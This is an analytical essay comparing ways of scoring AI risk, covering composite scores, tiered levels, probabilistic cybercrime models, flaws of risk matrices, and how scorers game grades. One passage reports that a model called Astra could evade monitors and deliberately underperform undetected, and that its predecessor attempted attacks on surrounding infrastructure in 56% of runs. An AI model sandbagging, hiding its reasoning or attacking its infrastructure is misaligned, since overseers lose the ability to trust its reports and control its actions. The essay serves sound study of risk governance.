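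A different complaint is that two levels are too few. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, regrets that OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its original scale. The post concedes that these levels triggered nothing, since every model was at least Low and everyone accepted the release of Medium ones, but says they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Two levels are enough to trigger safeguards, but they show progress poorly. Someone who followed only the cybersecurity level would have seen "treated as High" in February 2026 and then, in August, that Critical was possible, with no sign in between of how quickly models were approaching it.

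Astra's launch also shows what a combined safety score could hide. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor. It is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. An average of the three results could show an improvement, even though the third is a problem for a company that relies on monitoring as a safeguard.

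### Risk tiers

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, whereas risk tiers describe how much harm to expect from it. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, called for providers to use risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford, sets out how they might work. A developer divides each risk into bands, such as acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable, and commits in advance to a response for each band. To place a model in a band, the developer has to consider who might use it and how well defended the targets are, as well as what the model can do.

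Capability tests are simpler to run, but Caputo and colleagues list several weaknesses. A model may be weak on most tasks in an area and dangerously strong on one, so a test that samples the wrong tasks will miss the danger. The tests also do not show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed.

Another argument for separate levels, from the memo, is that the best evidence differs from one risk to another. Cyberattacks already have reporting systems and a long record, and attacks on weak targets will probably come before attacks on strong ones, so developers can estimate likelihood and severity. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable record. For that risk, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios, ranging from partial versions of a disaster to a full one. If even that is impossible, they would use capability thresholds. An estimate of yearly losses and a scenario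 tier are in different units, and converting both into scores that can be added would discard most of what the assessors learned.

They also want safety buffers around the boundaries between tiers. If a tier begins at 60% on some test and the result could be wrong by five points, a buffer would put a model that scores 56% in the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is less accurate and where the tier is more severe. This makes caution about borderline models a standing rule, so the developer does not have to decide each time how cautious to be.

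It is less clear who chooses the safeguards for each tier. A developer could pick any combination that brings the risk below an agreed limit, which rewards cheap and effective safeguards, or a regulator could prescribe them regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think prescription may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

### Levels of autonomy

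Autonomy is a good candidate for its own level because the organisation using an agent can change it without changing the model. Liu and colleagues trace such scales back to a ten-level one for controlling undersea vehicles, and adopt the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the user's role. Take an agent that helps a clerk to pay suppliers:

1. Operator: the clerk directs every step and the agent acts on command.
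2. Collaborator: the clerk and the agent plan and carry out the work together.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the clerk for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent asks only in specified risky cases, such as payments above a certain amount.
5. Observer: the agent does everything and the clerk can only watch.

Someone who wants to make this agent safer can see from its autonomy level which change to consider. This is harder to see if the bank combines that level with a capability grade. ExxonMobil's reviewers keep the two separate for this reason. They give each agent a pair of grades, such as C4 and A2, so nobody has to decide how many points of capability equal one point of autonomy.

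The drawback is that profiles often don't produce a ranking. An agent at C4 and A1 has higher capability but lower autonomy than one at C2 and A4, so the profiles alone don't determine which one a reviewer should look at first. Longer profiles make this worse. If two systems were graded at random from 1 to 4 on three dimensions, one would be at least as high as the other on every dimension about 47% of the time. With twelve dimensions graded 1 to 3, this drops to 1.5%. Real grades tend to rise together, so the problem is milder in practice, but an organisation with hundreds of agents still needs another rule to rank them.

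### Twelve dimensions and one tier

The framework that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026 tries to provide such a rule without letting an average hide a severe grade. A single 3 on any of its twelve dimensions puts an agent in the High tier, whatever its average.

The average grade and the highest grade can rank two systems in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues give an illustrative profile of a decision-support system, which might advise doctors or financial staff. It has eight 1s, three 2s and a single 3, for data sensitivity, because it reads regulated data. An imaginary agent that gets a 2 on everything would have a higher average but a lower top grade. That agent acts while a person can step in, edits content, works across several internal systems and can undo only some of its actions.

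| | Decision-support system | Agent with all 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 17 | 24 |
| Average | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Highest grade | 3 | 2 |
| Tier | High | Medium |

The second agent is clearly riskier by average grade, and the first agent's average falls below 1.5, Liu and colleagues' cutoff between Low and Medium. Ranking the agents by their highest grade reverses the order, which Liu and colleagues defend by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

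For this system, that seems too strong. Two of its scores are 1 because its outputs are constrained and it can reach only one internal system. Both limits make it harder for regulated data to leak, so they affect the same risk as the data itself. The rule is easier to defend as a precaution in case controls fail. If someone connects the system to email next year and nobody reassesses it, the constraint on its outputs is gone but the sensitive data is still there. Caputo and colleagues similarly argue that the most capable models may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards they have, if attackers can remove those safeguards.

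The highest-grade rule also puts many systems in the upper tiers. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues profile, four are High, three are Medium and none is Low. A tool that only suggests the next line of code is Medium, even though such tools should be in the lowest tier according to another part of the framework. An agent is Low only if it gets a 1 on all twelve dimensions, and each extra dimension is another chance to get a higher grade. If 10% of agents got a 3 on any given dimension, independently of the others, then 27% of agents would be High on a three-dimension scale and 72% on a twelve-dimension one. Both figures would be lower if the grades were correlated, but adding dimensions to be thorough will still make High less informative.

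Liu and colleagues consider the objection that this is too restrictive. They mention voice technology in the UK's National Health Service, which had high-risk features and now makes clinical work much more efficient. They answer that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, which will help the product last. This is reasonable as long as a High rating leads to more checks and not a ban. In their framework, it leads to controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and perhaps board approval.

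However, those controls depend on the tier, not on the dimension that caused it, so a system that reads medical records and a robot that could injure someone start with the same list. A separate checklist, which covers personal data and financial transactions among other topics, then adjusts the recommendations. The framework thus protects severe grades from averaging, but it partly loses the other advantage of separate levels, which is matching each danger to its own safeguard.

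### A gate on every dimension

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes keeping the dimensions separate until the decision. Assessors score a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. A regulator sets a threshold for each dimension based on the country and the use, and the system gets permission only if it clears all of them. Suppose a hospital system needs 70 on each dimension and scores 90 on four but 62 on control. It would be refused permission even though its average is 84.4. Saparning compares this with an aircraft that is mechanically sound but grounded because its paperwork is incomplete.

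Each score comes with a confidence interval, and in safety-critical uses the lower end of the interval must also clear the threshold. A control score of 75 that could plausibly be 66 would therefore fail. Missing evidence stops the process before any scoring, so an applicant cannot gain by leaving a question unanswered.

Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but then requires it to be high. The gate makes sense only if the risk scale is reversed, so that 100 means the least risk, and the externality scale needs the same change. He also allows weighted averages for low-risk administrative systems. This exception is sensible, since gating every dimension would be excessive for a tool that books meeting rooms, but someone has to decide that a system is low-risk before scoring it.

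### Dangers that come from combinations

Separate levels can miss a danger that arises only when two properties occur together. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also pursue a long plan without direction. Such a model might evade the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI would then lose its ability to track the other risks, including those in categories where the model's level was low.

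OpenAI deals with this through explicit rules for particular combinations. Long-range autonomy has no High or Critical level. But if a model reaches High in any category, the company must report on its safeguards against misalignment. If tests also show that the model can undermine safeguards, the safety argument must still hold. Such rules are easy to read and check, but they cover only combinations that someone has thought of. Astra's ability to evade monitoring in adversarial tests suggests that the combinations matter.

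Agents that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so a group of Medium agents is always Medium. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that every agent can pass its own test while the whole system does something nobody intended. In their simulation, when the bank's trading agent fails a test, the system blocks the six agents that depend on it directly or indirectly. One of these only formats reports, yet its composite score rises from 4.8 to 29.8. This helps contain a known failure, but it happens only when an agent fails, so it does not address the danger Narayanan and Nagaraj describe.

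The same problem exists between companies. Caputo and colleagues note that researchers mostly examine each developer's process separately, although society bears the risk from all of them. If five developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4.9%.

If the scores on each dimension are added together, a point of autonomy counts the same whether the model is very good at hacking or very bad at it. Multiplying the scores accounts for combinations, but it treats every dimension as interacting with every other in the same way. Separate levels with a few written rules for known combinations at least show which interactions the designers considered.

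### When one rating decides

Under a highest-grade rule, one wrong rating can determine an agent's tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and an assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of twelve dimensions. If the errors are independent, the agent has about a 22% chance of being placed in the High tier by mistake. One such error would barely change an average.

A single wrong grade can also put a system too low, as seems to happen in one of the illustrative profiles by Liu and colleagues. They describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, and their scale gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet their transaction agent gets a 1 on that dimension, the grade for systems that only read or advise. Changing the 1 to a 3 would raise the average only from 1.25 to 1.42 but move the agent from Medium to High.

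Supporters can reply that this error is easy to find because a single grade can decide the tier. A reviewer who doubts a High tier needs to check only the 3s, and one who doubts a Medium tier can look for any 1 or 2 that should have been a 3. In an average, the same mistake would move the result by less than 0.2 and probably go unnoticed. The team has good reason to challenge a wrong 3, which usually means an unnecessary review, but not a wrong 1, which leaves a payment agent with lighter controls. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on the low grades than on the high ones.

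## The case for probabilities instead of grades

Composite scores and separate levels both start from grades, and a grade doesn't correspond to a fixed quantity. Two agents could both get a 3 for potential harm even if one might cause $100,000 in losses and the other $10 billion. The third camp would replace the grades with estimates of how likely a specified harm is and how much damage it would do.

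Criticism of grades is aimed mainly at the risk matrix, which assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood grade and impact grade. Most AI scales rate other dimensions, but they also group very unequal quantities into a few grades, so much of the criticism applies to them too.

### What grades hide

According to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same grade even though one hazard is far worse.

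The top grade often hides the largest differences between risks because it has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises a study of the oil and gas industry, describes a matrix whose highest category covers all losses above $20 million. A $50 billion loss, on the scale of BP's from the Macondo blowout, gets the same grade as a loss of just over $20 million. The researchers also found that a small change in the boundaries between categories could reorder the risks. The Cloud Security Alliance's impact rating for AI systems has a similar weakness, since High always counts as three times Low, however large the losses are.

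### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

Cox's best-known result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that a coin toss would rank the risks better. His example uses a two-by-two matrix in which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Risks that are high on both are graded high, risks that are low on both are graded low, and the rest are graded medium. Severity equals 0.75 minus probability, so more likely harms are less severe.

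| | Probability | Severity | Grade | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First risk | 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Second risk | 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |

Expected loss is probability times severity, which is the average loss if the same situation arose many times. The second risk has about twice the expected loss of the first but gets the lower grade.

The matrix ranks every such pair the wrong way round when one risk is medium and the other is low. When two numbers must add up to 0.75, their product is largest when they are equal, at 0.375 each, and shrinks as they move apart. The low cell contains the risks whose two numbers are close together, with products above 0.125. The medium cells contain the risks whose numbers are further apart, with products below 0.125. If the risks are spread evenly along the line and ties are broken by a coin toss, using the matrix identifies the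 larger risk only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss alone.

The result depends on severity and probability being negatively related. If severity always equalled probability, every low risk would have an expected loss below 0.25 and every high risk one above it, so the matrix would never rank two risks with different grades in the wrong order. But negative relationships are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk managers work hardest on the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rarer. AI risks probably follow the same pattern, since chatbots often make minor mistakes and catastrophes are expected to be rare.

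A better choice of colours can't fully solve this, because points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve on a graph of probability against severity, while the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, from the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains that Cox therefore set three weaker conditions. Every red (top-level) risk must be larger than every green (bottom-level) one, small changes must never move a risk straight from green to red, and cells with similar risks must have the same colour as far as possible. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the only scheme that meets all three conditions has a red top right cell, a green bottom row and left column, and yellow in the remaining cells.

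Even this scheme can give a lower rating to the risk with the larger expected loss. If each axis is divided into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with an expected loss of 0.30, while a 35% chance of a harm with severity 0.35 is yellow, with an expected loss of about 0.12.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including doing arithmetic on ordinal grades, as OWASP's score does. It repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the top frequency grade, but the small spills count as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical. The first leak is therefore rated medium risk and the second high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second loses ten.

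It is less clear how often this happens with real hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues placed twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions on a matrix, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 and severity criteria from the UK's National Health Service. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. The matrix hid large differences, as the risks in its low category varied a thousandfold. But every infection in the medium category had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the low one. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four invented hazards that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that people should keep using matrices, with care, and should not let them drive decisions. The grading criteria may have helped prevent reversals, because each frequency step covered a tenfold range,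 whereas Cox's example divides a simple scale in half.

### Grades and the price of safeguards

A grade is also little help in deciding how much to spend on safeguards. Suppose a company runs two payment agents, and a serious failure of either would cost $10 million. The first has a 20% chance of such a failure this year and the second has 11%. The company grades any chance above 10% as "likely". For the same price, it can reduce the first agent's risk to 12% or the second's to 9%.

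The first option lowers the expected loss by $800,000 and leaves the grade unchanged. The second lowers it by $200,000 but moves the agent down a grade. A manager who wants fewer agents in the "likely" category will choose the second, even though it reduces the expected loss by a quarter as much.

Developers of frontier models have a version of this problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a technical report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), argues that if a company ties safeguards to capability levels, as OpenAI does, but never measures the risk itself, it can't know how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

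### From hazard to expected loss

The proposed replacement is a model of how a particular harm would happen. The following example models a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Its numbers are invented, but its structure follows the models that Murray and colleagues built.

1. Describe the path from hazard to harm. Criminals break into small companies through software that is exposed to the internet, spread through the network and encrypt the files.
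2. Estimate how often someone tries. If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, there are 1,000 attempts.
3. Give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the chances are 0.2 for getting in, 0.5 for spreading and 0.5 for encrypting the files, then 5% of attempts succeed, which means 50 attacks a year.
4. Estimate the loss. At $200,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $10 million a year.
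5. Replace each number with a range. A computer then picks a value from every range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.
6. Change the numbers to show the effects of AI and of each safeguard. If AI raises the chance of getting in from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected loss rises to $15 million. If a safeguard brings that chance down to 0.24, the loss falls to $12 million, so the safeguard prevents $3 million of damage a year.

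In symbols:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

where P(success) is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Unlike a sum of grades, this product follows from a claim about the world, that the attack fails if any step fails. A critic can dispute that claim. For example, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers sometimes use a tactic that helps but is not essential, which their model can't represent.

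*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that estimates in ordinary units let people compare AI with better-studied risks in other industries. A capability grade of C4 can't be compared with anything outside ExxonMobil.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first used incident data and case studies to estimate yearly losses if AI gave attackers no real help. They then asked how those losses would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve certain tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

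The step from test results to crime rates relies on judgement. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only one step of an attack, the development and use of malware. The new study covered a whole model, for ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert would have had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason, so the team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

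To cover the other eight models, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated losses. They rose significantly further if AI could solve every task in the two tests. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and more damage per attack, in proportions that varied by scenario.

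The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Across the whole ransomware model, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in losses than Claude's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

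The simulated losses based on the human estimates were also very lopsided. Their mean was higher than three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes determined much of the expected loss. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert's value for AI-assisted attacks was a third of their value without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The experts' stated uncertainty also didn't reliably show which estimates were far from the group average. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their estimates from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts, with a mean of 0.38.

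Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. Neither test measures social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the phishing estimates are extrapolated from puzzles about code. Seven out of nine is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude supplied the AI estimates for most of the models.

Still, the exercise shows an advantage of probabilities over grades. If one assessor gives a model a 2 for misuse and another gives it a 3, it may be hard to find out why. Here, the disagreement is mostly about how many criminals would join in and how much damage they would do, and much less about whether each step would work. Better data on the number of attackers would therefore help more than another hacking test.

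### Probabilities that turn back into grades

Cybercrime leaves records and its harm can be measured in money, but in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover every risk that an AI system poses to society. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power, where engineers use it to calculate the chance that a sequence of failures will damage the reactor core.

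The method usually relies on breaking a system into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this works badly for AI because nobody can divide a language model into components the way an engineer divides a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. A model may also develop ways to fail that its designers never considered, which an electrical transformer can't do.

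In their version, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it can access. They trace how each could lead to harm in society, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the answers into a report card.

However, the estimates are bands, each of which may cover a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues say that exact probabilities can't be obtained for new or very rare events. The framework then maps each pair of severity and likelihood levels to a risk level from 0 to 9, which is again a graded scale.

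Grades lose information even when their bands are defined numerically, and they can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one band covers probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and another covers 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A risk that falls in both bands can have anywhere from 0.1 to 10 expected deaths, a hundredfold range. A risk near the top of both, with a probability of 0.0009 and 9,000 deaths, has 8.1 expected deaths. A risk just inside the next probability band, with a probability of 0.0011 and 1,100 deaths, has about 1.2, but its likelihood grade is one level higher.

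But these bands are better than labels such as "likely" and "severe", because their boundaries are in real units. They also limit how large the errors can be. If the risk level rose by one for every tenfold band, two risks in neighbouring levels could be in the wrong order by a factor of at most ten, and two risks at least two levels apart would always be in the right order. The remaining case for probabilities is then that every grade should have a stated numerical range and a written path to harm. Composite scores and separate levels could both meet these requirements.

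### How people read the numbers

Numerical ranges help only if readers notice them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. The experiments used the likelihood categories from the UK's National Risk Register, most of which are about five times as likely as the category below.

In the first experiment, participants saw flood risks on a standard matrix, on one of two redesigned matrices, or in a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the likelihood more. People with the standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and people with the text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the redesigned matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly but significantly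 better than people with the text.

The second experiment also changed the labels. Some participants saw steps numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each step was five times as large as the last. The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the labels 1 to 5 and 10.4 with the labels that grew fivefold. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the ratio off the labels.

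People who see "4" and "5" tend to forget how far apart the two are, even when someone has just told them. Labels that show the distance, such as 25 and 125, would be an easy improvement to AI scales, provided that the designers know roughly how far apart the steps are. If they don't, such labels imply knowledge that nobody has. Sutherland and colleagues recognise this danger but consider vague words worse, because intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

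The experiments are limited evidence about AI assessors. The participants were members of the public, most had little experience with matrices, and each matrix showed only one or two risks. Even with the better labels, participants got 58% of the comparison questions right. The experiments also tested whether people understood grades that someone else had assigned, not whether the grades were correct.

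### When nobody knows the probability

The strongest reply to the third camp is that the worst AI harms have no base rate, meaning no record of how often they have happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that expert estimates may be necessary for rare and severe harms, but says researchers have hardly studied how well such estimates work for frontier AI.

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, or 50 expected deaths a year. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to the two orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200, or three expected deaths a year. Both averages are defensible, so the choice between them affects the answer as much as the choice of weights affects a composite score. A reader who sees only "50 deaths" might mistake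 it for a measurement.

Missing data can also distort which risks get modeled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) criticizes the common practice of building scenarios and estimating numbers separately. The numbers then cover whatever has data, which may not be what matters most for the harm, and the scenarios produce no probabilities to use in decisions.

In their 2025 Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues would use scenario tiers for loss of control and any other risk whose error bars would be unacceptably wide. They also doubt that some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, can be quantified at all. Murray and Wisakanto, two leading supporters of quantification, co-wrote the memo, so they have endorsed scenario tiers for the risks that are hardest to quantify.

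Caputo and colleagues would keep a kind of matrix even for risks with good numerical estimates. In their example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might not be. A matrix with actual probabilities on one axis can still rank two risks in the wrong order, but an assessor who has the figures can multiply them to check the ranking.

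Someone must also decide how much risk is too much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends estimating risk with networks of linked probabilities, but says that even precise estimates would leave that decision to society. Developers have not always made their own decision explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company 0% on whether it states the risk it will tolerate as a probability and a severity.

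Krisper concedes that a quantitative model can omit an important factor just as a matrix can, and that its users may wait years to learn whether it was right. An assessor can also shade the probabilities. In a scenario with ten necessary steps, lowering each probability by a tenth of its value cuts the estimated risk by 65%, although each change on its own would look like a reasonable difference of opinion. If the assessor publishes the numbers, critics can challenge each one, but they may have no better evidence about a harm that has never happened.

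## The case that the scorer's interest matters more than the scale

Sums, separate levels and probabilities all start with someone choosing a number. The fourth camp asks who that person is and what they would lose if the number were high. If a team grades its own system, and a high grade means it must delay its launch or pay for an outside review, this camp expects the team's grades to drift downwards whatever scale it uses.

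Risk scores can end up too low even when nobody is dishonest, because scorers can favor the lower of two defensible grades. The lower grade saves the team money now, while any harm from a wrong grade comes later and often falls on someone else. These choices all lower the score, so they add up instead of partly cancelling out as honest errors do.

Changing the design of the scale only changes how a team that wants a low score can push for one. If the scale sums item scores, the team can lower several of them slightly. If the overall grade is the highest grade on any dimension, a team with a single 3 only has to argue that grade down. If the team has to estimate the probability of each step, it can lower each estimate slightly.

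Scorers probably shift grades in whichever direction suits them, which is not always downwards. A security department that gets a bigger budget when it finds serious risks has a reason to grade high, and so does an official who expects to be blamed for an accident. For AI systems, the scorer is often the company that built the system or the organisation that wants to use it, and both usually gain from a low grade.

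### Measures that carry consequences

Social scientists described this problem long before anyone graded AI agents. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the number will distort the activity it should monitor. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had far more elaborate safeguards. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions. He also described a crackdown on crime that led police to record offences in less serious categories, which is close to an assessor writing 2 instead of 3. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

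The economist Charles Goodhart came to a similar view through monetary policy. Some statistical relationships that central banks relied on weakened in the early 1970s, and the breakdown seemed worst for the figures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line. The same problem can affect AI scales. The number of tools an agent has may be a fair guide to its risk until a bank uses that number to decide how much checking the agent needs, which gives the agent's developers a reason to register two tools as one.

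*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines targets in England's public health service. From 2001, the government gave each health organisation a star rating, a single score that summarised about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood define gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point", or letting performance fall where no target applies. They cite a voter who complained to Tony Blair in 2005 about a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. The voter said that patients in many places could no longer book an appointment further ahead than that.

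Bevan and Hood divide people into four groups by how they respond to such targets. "Saints" volunteer their own failures. St George's, a hospital trust, twice reported bad results in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme on its own initiative. "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures but don't hide them either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and falsify data to hide what they are doing. A target system works only if the first two groups are large and stay honest. Bevan and Hood fear that they won't, because honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to behave like the gamers.

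A regulator who sees only a good result can't tell which group produced it. In the same way, a low risk grade for an AI agent has at least four possible explanations:

- The agent is safe.
- It is safe on the dimensions that the scale covers and dangerous on one that the scale leaves out.
- The team met the wording of the scale but not its purpose, for example by having a person approve every action without reading it.
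- The team misreported the facts.

### Six ways to lower a grade

Two examples from the composite scales show how little it can take to lower a grade. The first is a hypothetical Canadian government project with 90 of the 169 risk points (53%), which puts it at Level III. The second is OWASP's cascading failure, in which a crafted message passes through one agent and crashes others downstream. It scores 9.4 (Critical). Each row of the table assumes the real risk stays the same.

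| Method | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade an item | Rate three of the ten agent factors "partial" instead of "full" | 9.4, Critical | 8.9, High |
| Narrow what counts as the system | Split the project into two that get 60 points each | 53%, Level III | 36% each, Level II |
| Claim mitigation credit | Collect 62 of the 77 mitigation points | 53%, Level III | 45%, Level II |
| Leave answers unknown | Avoid finding out facts that would add six points | 53%, Level III | 49.7%, Level II |
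| Test weakly | Find no working exploit and call the attack theoretical | 9.4, Critical | 8.3, High |
| Redefine the levels | Raise the top of Level II from 50% to 55% | 53%, Level III | 53%, Level II |

Assessors can easily shade a score because the rating descriptions overlap. For traceability, OWASP gives a "partial" rating to an agent with fragmented logs and "black box" reasoning, and a "full" rating to one with low visibility, where nobody can trace why it acted. An assessor could defend either rating for many agents built on language models. Choosing the lower rating on three factors cuts the factor sum in the cascading-failure example from 8 to 6.5, which takes the flaw out of the Critical band.

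Splitting a system works when each part looks harmless on its own. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies may break up or rebrand high-risk AI systems to stay under regulatory thresholds, or move functions to another organisation or country. It gives no data on how often this happens. In the Canadian example, the two halves total 120 points, compared with 90 for the original system, because some answers count twice. Each half still gets a lower level than the original, and neither form requires a description of what can go wrong when one half passes its results to the other.

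A developer that writes its own scale can also move the thresholds. OpenAI was revising its rules while it assessed Astra, though a revision may be an honest response to new evidence. It then put Astra at its highest level, which counts against the theory that developers always grade low, but the grade did not stop the release. A better test of that theory would be a model whose grade forced OpenAI to give up a release.

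### Credit for safeguards

Safeguards reduce risk, and a scale that ignored them would give teams less reason to install any. But the people claiming credit for safeguards often also judge whether those safeguards work.

For the Canadian project with 90 risk points, the 15% deduction takes off 13.5 points, which lowers the score to 76.5 and puts the project in Level II. The department could also reach Level II by taking six points off its risk answers, but if it already has 61 mitigation points, it needs only one more to earn the deduction. The Government of Canada asks whom the department consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail and whether the department has completed a privacy assessment. All of these can help, but the department could still earn points for a consultation that changed nothing.

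OWASP's "strong mitigation" label, which caps any score at 6.7, lowers the cascading failure's score from 9.4 to 6.3. With the same label, all ten of OWASP's worked examples would be rated Medium, with scores from 4.7 to 6.7. Seven of them are Critical without it, including a water-treatment agent that shuts off a city's supply after malware feeds it false data.

The label lowers the score even more than removing what makes the agent dangerous would. If all ten agent factors in the cascading-failure example dropped to zero, so that the agents had no autonomy, powerful tools or memory, the flaw would keep its original severity score of 7.1, which is High. A team that wants a Medium grade is therefore better off arguing about its safeguards than redesigning its agents.

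OWASP has partly anticipated this. It gives no credit for safeguards by default, and a "strong" rating requires effective safeguards that someone has validated and that hold up in real operation. Safeguards untested against realistic attacks can be rated "partial" at most. An assessor who follows these rules can't get the lowest multiplier just by asserting that the safeguards work.

But the validation may happen inside the organisation that wants the lower score. OWASP makes a lead assessor responsible for validating the inputs, and expects the agent's developers to help explain how the system deals with each risk. The developers have a stake in the result, because a committee uses the scores to help decide how much testing an agent needs before release and whether senior managers must approve it. The planned adjustment of the 0.67 multiplier will also rely on what organisations report about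 their own safeguards. If they report too favourably, the adjustment could lower scores for everyone who uses the scale.

### Unknown answers and weak tests

Canada gives unknown answers the lowest score, which can be enough to change a project's level. Risk questions are worth up to 2.6 points on average, so three unknown answers to average questions could remove up to 7.8 points, more than the six that the 90-point project needs to lose. The team can do this without lying, by filling in the form before anyone has checked where the training data came from or how the system performs for different groups.

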